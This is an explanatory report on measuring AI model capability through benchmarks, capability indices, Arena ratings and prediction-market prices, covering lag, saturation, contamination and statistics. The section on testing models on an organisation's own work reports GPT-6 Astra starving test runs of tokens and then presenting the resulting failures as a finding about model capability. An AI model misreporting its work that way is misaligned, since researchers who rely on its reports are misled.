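# Benchmarks, Arena Ratings and Market Signals as Measures of AI Model Capability

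## What signals are used to judge how capable AI models are?

Nobody can tell what an AI model is able to do by reading its code, so governments, companies and the public rely on outside signals. Most of these are of three kinds: scores on fixed tests; ratings based on people's votes between anonymous answers; and market or crowd signals, such as prediction-market prices, share prices, usage figures and forecasts. The three kinds sometimes give different results, which matters because some AI rules take effect only when a signal crosses a set threshold.

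In October 2026, a prediction market and a benchmark index ranked the leading AI companies very differently. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that on 13 October, traders on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, gave Google a 70% chance of having the "best AI model" at the end of the month. They gave Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Ten days later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the latest scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166.

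OpenAI did less well on a second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 13 October, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) put Opus 5.5 at 58, Meta's new Muse Wonder Full at 56 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Google's Argon had also scored 53 two weeks earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google led neither index and did not outscore OpenAI on either, so these scores do not easily explain why a market made Google at least seventy times likelier than OpenAI to finish first.

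The contract terms explain this. The sister contract for the end of the year pays on whichever company holds first place on the leaderboard of Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers (Polymarket Explorer, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*). Google's Argon had led Arena's text leaderboard since about 1 October, with 1525 points to 1509 for Opus 5.5 (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). Traders were therefore estimating whether Google would keep its lead for another eighteen days, and 70% looks reasonable. Arena and benchmark rankings still differed on 22 November, when Google models held the top three places on Arena's text list but the newest of them, Gemini 4 Neon, had just come third on the Artificial Analysis index (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

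### The three families

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score is usually a percentage. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. When the best models score this close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer separate them, a problem researchers call saturation. Scores can also be too high because of contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers instead of solving the problems. The test setup also affects scores, sometimes by a large amount. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and collects its answers) and 99.9% with another, according to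 EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). Some tests report results in hours instead of percentages, using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Because individual benchmarks saturate, some groups publish a capability index, a single number for each model estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's index uses 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. It assumes that a model's accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with its capability over most of a benchmark's range. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models' results. For example, suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard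 one. Model B takes only the easy test and scores 70%, while model C takes only the hard test and scores 40%. C beat A and A beat B, so C ranks highest.

A single number is a fair summary of a model's capability only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is mostly the case. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, though some of that correlation arises because models released years apart differ on nearly everything. The exceptions can matter a good deal to a buyer or a regulator. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an early reading in which GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's index overall and in mathematics, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

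An arena rating is a score computed from many votes in which people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The main site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads two answers, votes, and then learns which models wrote them. Votes cast after seeing the names do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, turns the wins and losses into ratings. The gaps at the top are small. Argon's 16-point lead over Opus 5.5 means voters would prefer Argon's answer in roughly 52 of 100 meetings. Arena can also apply style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from a rating. It also has a provisional rating, the AutoEval score, computed from the votes of a model trained to predict human preferences. Rankings depend heavily on what people ask the models to do. According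 to 杨, Argon was second on Arena's text list in late November and eleventh on its list for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps.

Market and crowd signals are the most varied group. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Each contract has a resolution source, the published figure or document that decides whether it pays. The source need not be Arena. One contract on Kalshi, a betting exchange, settles on the coding score of a benchmark called LiveBench. In August 2026 traders there priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents on the dollar, implying a chance of nearly 60%, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35% and put OpenAI slightly ahead, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Two crowd signals can therefore differ widely on the same question. Share prices also move on model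 news. Meta's rose about 4% on the day it launched Muse Wonder, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Usage figures count a product's customers or the work they give it, and forecasts are people's estimates of what models will be able to do by some date.

### How a price expresses a probability

Suppose a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 if Google comes first and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks Google's chance is 80% expects to collect 80 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents, so they would buy. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% would rather sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance, so people read a price of 70 cents as a probability of about 70%.

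Prediction market prices give only rough probabilities. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a market on the company's stock-market listing, one outcome cost 68.3 cents to back and 37.3 cents to bet against. A pair of these contracts pays one dollar in total, so betting against at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling at 62.7 cents. The implied probability was therefore between 62.7% and 68.3%, and the displayed 66% is the rounded midpoint. Traders also want a return for tying up their money, which pulls prices on distant events away from their actual estimates.

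### Four properties of a signal

Much of the confusion in October came from failing to distinguish what a signal measures, how often it is updated, how old its information is, and how noisy it is.

Signals often measure something narrower than their names suggest. Even a capability index, the most general test-based signal, measures success on tasks that can be turned into a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

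A signal can update often and still reflect old information. A Polymarket price, for example, can change every second. But according to 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), Google has confirmed that a model which appeared on Arena on 15 September under the label "3.8 Flash" was really Argon. The price on 13 October therefore rested largely on the qualities of a model that had existed for at least four weeks.

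Noise is movement in a signal that is unrelated to what the signal is meant to measure. Epoch AI scores Google's older Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with an uncertainty interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. It estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval is as wide as about half a year of progress. Arena's top ratings look steadier. Two undated snapshots of its text list show Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, at 1,527 and 1,526. However, Arena ratings measure which answers voters like, so even a prompt and precise rating may not measure capability.

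Scores are also hard to compare over time when the scale changes. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 for the model on 3 September, but by the end of the month the firm listed it at 53. The most likely reason is that the firm rebuilt its index in between, since nothing suggests that the model got worse.

### The stages of lag

Lag is the time between a capability coming into existence and a signal showing it. It builds up in stages, and a rule that waits for the signal adds one more. The dates here are invented:

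| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finishes training the model | 1 March | – |
| Its staff begin to use the model | 20 March | 19 |
| The developer releases it | 1 June | 73 |
| Outside testers run their benchmarks | 10 June | 9 |
| An index publishes the score | 24 June | 14 |
| A duty under a rule takes effect | 1 September | 69 |

The signal lags the capability by 115 days, and the rule takes effect after 184 days. Testing and publication account for only 23 of those days, so even if both were instant, the rule would still take effect more than five months after the capability appeared. Most of the delay occurs before the developer releases the model and after the score is published.

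Because AI models are released long after they are built, the frontier differs from the public frontier. The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not, and the public frontier is the most capable released models. Signals built from released models describe only the public frontier and don't cover unreleased models that companies use internally.

Real cases are less orderly than the table. Arena's visitors were voting on Argon by 15 September, but Arena adds a codenamed model to its public list only once the developer has cleared it for release. Google gave the model to selected partners on 30 September, and Artificial Analysis published a score the same day. Arena added its rating about a day later, as recorded in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 13 October, so two public scores existed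 nearly two weeks before most people could use the model. The starting point can also be unclear, because some of a model's capability may emerge only when it is given a better harness, long after training ends, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results suggest.

### Why rules need signals

A government that wants stricter duties for the most capable models has to say which models those are. Naming them in the law is impractical because no legislature could update the law fast enough. First place on Arena's text list, for example, changed hands twice in under two months that autumn. Leaving the choice to an official is quicker, but companies cannot plan around that official's judgement and courts would struggle to review it. A published number has the advantage of being the same for everyone. Governments usually set a threshold, the value of a signal at which a rule imposes a duty or permits an action.

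Companies also set their own capability thresholds. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026) reports that two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could test the model before anyone outside had it, which avoided several of the delays that affect other signals, but outsiders have to trust the company's own measurement.

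A threshold on a public signal avoids that problem but has all the signal's weaknesses. For example, a rule that applied to any model scoring 168 or more on Epoch's index would, in late October, have covered GPT-6 Astra (169) and GPT-6.1 Sol (168) but not Argon (166). If the uncertainty was similar to that for Gemini 3 Pro, though, a three-point gap is too small to tell the models apart with confidence. In Lee's earlier reading, Astra scored 166, so the rule would have missed it. Anyone drafting such a rule must first choose a signal, and the candidates differ on all four properties.

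| Signal | What it measures | How often it updates | Age of its information | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Success on one set of tasks in one setup | When someone runs the test | Dates from the test run | Few tasks, or a single run |
| Capability index | General performance across benchmarks | When new results come in | As old as the results behind it | Missing results for a model |
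| Arena rating | Voters' preferences between answers | As votes accumulate | A mix of recent and older votes | Few votes on a new model |
| Prediction-market price | The likely state of the resolution source on a set date | With every trade | Whatever traders know about that source | Thin trading |
| Share price | Expected profits of a whole company | With every trade | Public news and traders' guesses | All the company's other business |
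| Usage figures | Adoption of a product | When the company reports | The period counted | Shifting definitions of a user |
| Forecast | Opinion about future capability | When forecasters revise | What forecasters knew on the day | Small panels |

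## How do benchmark scores fall behind the models they test?

A benchmark stays the same while models change, and its scores go out of date through saturation, contamination, and delays in testing new models and publishing the results. Saturation and contamination make the scores less accurate measures of capability, whereas delays leave them accurate but old.

### Saturation

Suppose a test has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model that answers everything correctly gets 190 marks, or 95%. Suppose one model scores 94% and another 95%. The 95% model may have got all 190 sound questions right, while the other missed two. In that case, the leader has the highest score that correct answers can earn, and a far more capable model would also score 95%. But the 95% model may instead have got only 187 sound questions right and matched the faulty key on three more, by luck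 or because it saw the key in training. If the 94% model got 188 sound questions right, it would then be slightly better despite its lower score. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. A score of 98% on this test would be a warning sign, since it would require at least six wrong answers that matched the key.

Scores near the maximum also rise very little when a model improves, even if every question is sound. Statisticians usually describe the link between capability and accuracy with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 100%. On that curve, the same gain in capability raises one model's score from 50% to 73%, another's from 95% to 98%, and a third's from 99% to 99.6%. On a 200-question test, the last of these gains is about one question. The most capable models are at the flat end of the curve, so the test stops distinguishing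 between them while it still distinguishes well between weaker models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Its saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. If the result is R, the index is e^(−R²), so a value near 1 means that the top models are indistinguishable. For a 200-question test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 94%, the index is 0.99.

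The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it sounds. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so 200 questions count as about 14. Using the full 200 lowers the index in the same example to 0.82. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts across their sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category (out of five). The index is also high for a hard test on which all the leading models do equally badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is difficult to separate from saturation in practice.

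Keeping test questions private seemed to make little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, although differences in the benchmarks' ages may explain some of that.

### Contamination

OpenAI gave up its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, about eighteen months after publishing it in August 2024. The benchmark, long the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description and the code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

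The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. Its reviewers studied 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix would fail. The flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, which suggests that a model working only from the descriptions would rarely score much above 84%.

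GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not specified in the problem description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, so memory could account for much of the apparent progress.

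To see how far the issue went, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. For some problems, all three models could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini did so given only the problem's identification number. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised each model's score. OpenAI published no corrected scores.

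OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. The old benchmark is still in use, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

### Waiting for a result

A sound test is still no use for a new model until someone runs it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a dated log of its estimates in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which makes the wait easy to measure. These are the models it added between September 2025 and February 2026, beside the dates when their developers released them:

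| Model | Released | Added to METR's log | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
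| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

The median wait between a model's release and METR's results was 15 days, but Gemini 3 Pro's results took eleven weeks. An evaluation needs at least one to two weeks. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and often has to restart some because the software or a task breaks. People then check suspicious runs for cheating. METR can publish results on release day only if it has had the model beforehand. It also skips some models. Months into 2026, its log had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so readers can't infer anything about a model from a missing estimate.

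Academic papers are much further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, or about nine months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. Publication adds further delay. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year.

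But most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so most of the test dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that give a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, or the estimated dates may be too late. Either way, the typical paper tests a model behind the frontier, and slightly over half of the abstracts describe their findings as about "AI" in general.

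### Renewing the questions

The most direct remedy for contamination is to keep changing the test. LiveBench, whose coding score settles one of the Kalshi contracts described earlier, regularly rewrites its questions so that models cannot rely on remembered answers, according to 商傳媒. A question written in June cannot have been in the training data of a model whose training ended in May. Rewritten questions protect less well than entirely new ones, because a model that has memorised how to solve the old version may still recognise the new one.

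Replacing a benchmark's questions makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model scores 86% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones. The new questions may be harder, the model may have memorised some of the old ones, or both. Testers can separate the two effects by running a model trained before either set existed. If that model drops from 60% to 58%, about two points of the first model's fall probably come from difficulty and the other four from memorisation. This estimate is approximate because harder questions may not lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by the same amount.

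New questions of the same difficulty don't prevent saturation either. In August 2026 the top coding score on LiveBench was 85.99, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.94 and its much older GPT-5.2 Codex scored 83.62. The older model's specialisation in code may partly explain why the two OpenAI scores are so close, but a third of a point is a very small gap for models several generations apart.

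### Putting different tests on one scale

A capability index deals with saturation by letting harder tests take over from easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model one capability value, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

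score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The three models from the earlier example show how the linking works. Model A scored 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, B scored 70% on the easy test only, and C scored 40% on the hard test only. If both slopes are set to 1 and the easy test's difficulty to 0, A's 90% gives it a capability of 2.20, the natural logarithm of 90/10. Its 30% on the hard test then gives that test a difficulty of 3.04. B's capability is 0.85 and C's is 2.64. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, 10% for B on the hard test and 93% for C on the easy one.

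The zero point and unit size of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, so Epoch sets them by convention. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the scale is based on about 165 models.

Because A is the only link between the two tests, an error in its scores affects the other estimates. If some of the hard questions were in A's training data and A would otherwise have scored 20% on the hard test, that test's true difficulty would be 3.58 and C's capability 3.18. The contamination would therefore have lowered the estimate for C, even though C's own score was not contaminated. With dozens of benchmarks and many overlapping models, one contaminated score matters much less, but a leak that affects most models on the same benchmark remains a problem.

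*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a similar formula. It first fits ten widely used "anchor" benchmarks to keep the scale consistent. The typical remaining error is large, which gives an idea of how much a single number leaves out. A model expected to score 50% on a benchmark will score between about 39% and 61% roughly two times in three. The method also pulls uncertain estimates towards the typical level for models that entered at about the same time. This is sensible for ordinary models, but the estimate for an exceptional new model with few published results will start too low and rise as scores come in.

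Another approach keeps the old benchmark and discards the questions that no longer help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies an item-response model to single questions, with an allowance for guessing:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope. The guessing floor, c, is 0.25 for a question with four options and zero for a free-response question. If the three most capable reference models all answer a question correctly, the method treats it as saturated and measures capability from the remaining questions alone.

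However, strong models solve nearly all of the sound questions in the 200-question test, so the questions they still fail are mostly the ten faulty ones. Similarly, OpenAI's audit found that most of the problems o3 kept failing were defective. The slope partly protects against this. If better models do no better on a question, its slope should be near zero and the question will count for little, provided enough models have answered it.

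### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR avoids abstract units by asking how long a task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that a single very slow attempt affects less). Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. In a simple form:

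chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time, k is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 33% chance on a four-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour one. If k is only 0.5, the chance reaches 80% only on tasks of seven and a half minutes or less. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are.

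Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

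The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

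### When the tasks run out

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes almost every task, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged collection had few tasks that the latest models could not do. A month later, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was more than twice the length of any task in the collection. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

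The choice of curve also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the tasks is slow and expensive. Getting two people to attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours of specialist work before any model testing began.

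On 20 November, six months after the warning, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That rise implies a doubling every 4.2 months, so growth has probably sped up recently, though the change of tasks could account for some of the difference. At the 3.6-month rate, the frontier horizon would have grown by about 60% during a wait as long as Gemini 3 Pro's.

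The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in human times as large as the usual variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if, say, METR had given its harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

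The time a person needs to complete a task is also becoming a weaker measure of the best models. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Once that happens, the time a person needs does little to predict which tasks a model will fail.

### Tools, prompts and computing budget

All of these methods start from what a model did in a particular test, which may be less than it can do. Researchers call this under-elicitation. A model may lack a tool it needs, receive a poor prompt or run out of computing budget before it finishes. GPT-6 Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, came from different harnesses. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing a harness on a small set of practice tasks, fixing failures unrelated to ability and checking that the model had enough tokens, the units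 of text that models read and write.

Early scores are the most likely to understate a model's capability, because testers have had little time to learn how a new model works best. An older model's score can also rise without any change to the model. For example, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so results from January and March may not be comparable.

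Small losses in performance can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5%, 63% remains, and if each reduces it by 10%, only 39% remains. They concede that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, because extra computing time can partly make up for a poor harness. Readers usually can't judge the loss themselves. Only 21% of papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, state in the full text whether reasoning was turned on.

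*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case of under-elicitation caused by an AI model acting as the researcher. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

### Testing models on an organisation's own work

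That experiment was part of Epoch's test of models on its own work, which also covers research planning and graphic design. Graders check each result against the requirements for a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but work that meets 65% of the requirements still has to be corrected. Models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at tasks that called for judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, it produced one that was too crowded to read easily.

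Hong found that by November there was a clear gap between the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people.

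A 17-point gap on a small set of hand-graded tasks from one organisation could shrink on a different set. Such a gap is still plausible, because two models can score the same on computer-graded benchmarks while one is better at deciding what to leave out of a chart.

This test will also become outdated. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could now usually do it in one try, and Epoch had begun to automate that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it takes the models' successes out of the average, so the score could stay at 65% from one round to the next even as models improve.

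## How fast does an arena rating respond to a new model?

Visitors to Arena bring new requests every day, so an arena rating can't run out of questions as a benchmark can, but it does need votes. A new model often appears on Arena's leaderboard within a day or two of its release. Collecting enough votes to distinguish it from the models rated closest to it can take far longer, and some improvements hardly affect the rating however many people vote.

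### From votes to a rating

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one AI model will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a 91% win rate. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 10-point lead means only 51.4%. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

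Arena did not start this way. When it launched in May 2023 it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in rating. With K at 32, a player who wins three games in a row against opponents rated at the player's starting level gains about 46 points. A smaller K gives steadier ratings, but a strong newcomer takes longer to reach its proper rating. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that whoever runs an Elo ranking has to choose how much one result should change it.

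LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, gives two reasons in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) for switching from Elo to Bradley–Terry. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes, but most AI models stay the same after release. Elo also suits chess because results arrive one at a time from all over the world, whereas LMSYS had every vote in one place and could fit the ratings to all of them at once. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

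Refitting helps a new model, because its rating comes straight from its own results and doesn't have to climb from a starting value. The drawback is that old votes count as much as recent ones. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, updating a rating vote by vote lets it adapt to change but keeps it from ever settling, while fitting it to all the votes does the opposite.

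An arena rating responds slowly when a developer changes a model without changing its name, because votes for the old and new versions are pooled. If a model has 10,000 votes and its developer then makes it 50 points better, another 1,000 votes will raise the pooled rating by less than five points. LMSYS had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, although a shift in what visitors asked for may explain some of the difference.

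### How many votes it takes

When two models are evenly matched, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. After 1,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, so the rating has a margin of about ±22 points. Reported margins are close to what this method predicts. In a copy of Arena's coding list from March 2026, published by AITNT (2026), a model with 2,100 votes had a margin of ±15.1 points, compared with a calculated ±14.9, and one with 2,800 votes had ±13.6, compared with ±12.9.

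Separating two close models takes many more votes. At a true gap of 10 points, the stronger model wins 51.4% of the time, and an observed gap of that size is statistically significant at the 95% level only after about 4,600 decisive votes between the two. With that many votes, the test would still detect the gap only about half the time, because chance could push the observed gap below the threshold for significance. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes.

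Arena pairs models largely at random, so it usually compares two leading models through their results against other models rather than against each other. Both ratings then contribute error, so each model needs about 9,300 votes for the same 95% test.

Gaps of under 10 points are normal at the top. On 22 November, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on the text list, and no two adjacent models were more than eight points apart (Arena, 2026). Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above the model's own, and Arena calculates the worst in a similar way. The rule is cautious. In the March coding list, Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 28 points, which a direct test would find significant, but their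 margins overlapped by about one point, so the rule alone would not rank one above the other.

### Getting onto the list

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes how a model gets a public rating. The model must be available to the general public worldwide, through downloadable weights, a paid API or a consumer service. Arena adds it to the site, collects at least 1,000 votes and usually more, waits for the rating to stabilise, and then publishes the rating. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

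Arena also tests models before their release. It shows them to visitors under code names, gives the developer the results privately and then takes the models down. A developer may test several variants this way. If the developer later releases one of them, Arena can publish its score immediately, marked "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version.

A developer can also get a public rating shortly before general release. To do so, it must let Arena's visitors chat with the model directly, promise publicly to release it within two weeks, and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rating before its general release, appears to have taken this route. Arena does not list a model that only selected partners can use unless its developer promises to release it within two weeks.

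The policy also requires Arena to remove a newly launched model from the list if its developer withdraws it within 30 days.

The 1,000-vote minimum is low for the precision readers want. Arena's text list was based on 9.2 million votes by late November, or about 7,000 a day since the site opened. Each vote compares two models, so if 100 models shared those votes equally, each would collect about 140 a day. At that rate, a new model would reach 1,000 votes in a week and 9,300 in a little over two months. Real waits are probably shorter, because recent traffic is likely above average. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also mentioned showing new and leading models more often.

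### Days from release to listing

Arena records the date each model joins a list. Most of the release dates below come from Epoch AI's model data. The date for Claude Fable 5 comes from Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), the date for GPT-5.6 Sol from Polinder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* (2026), and the date for GPT-6 Astra from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

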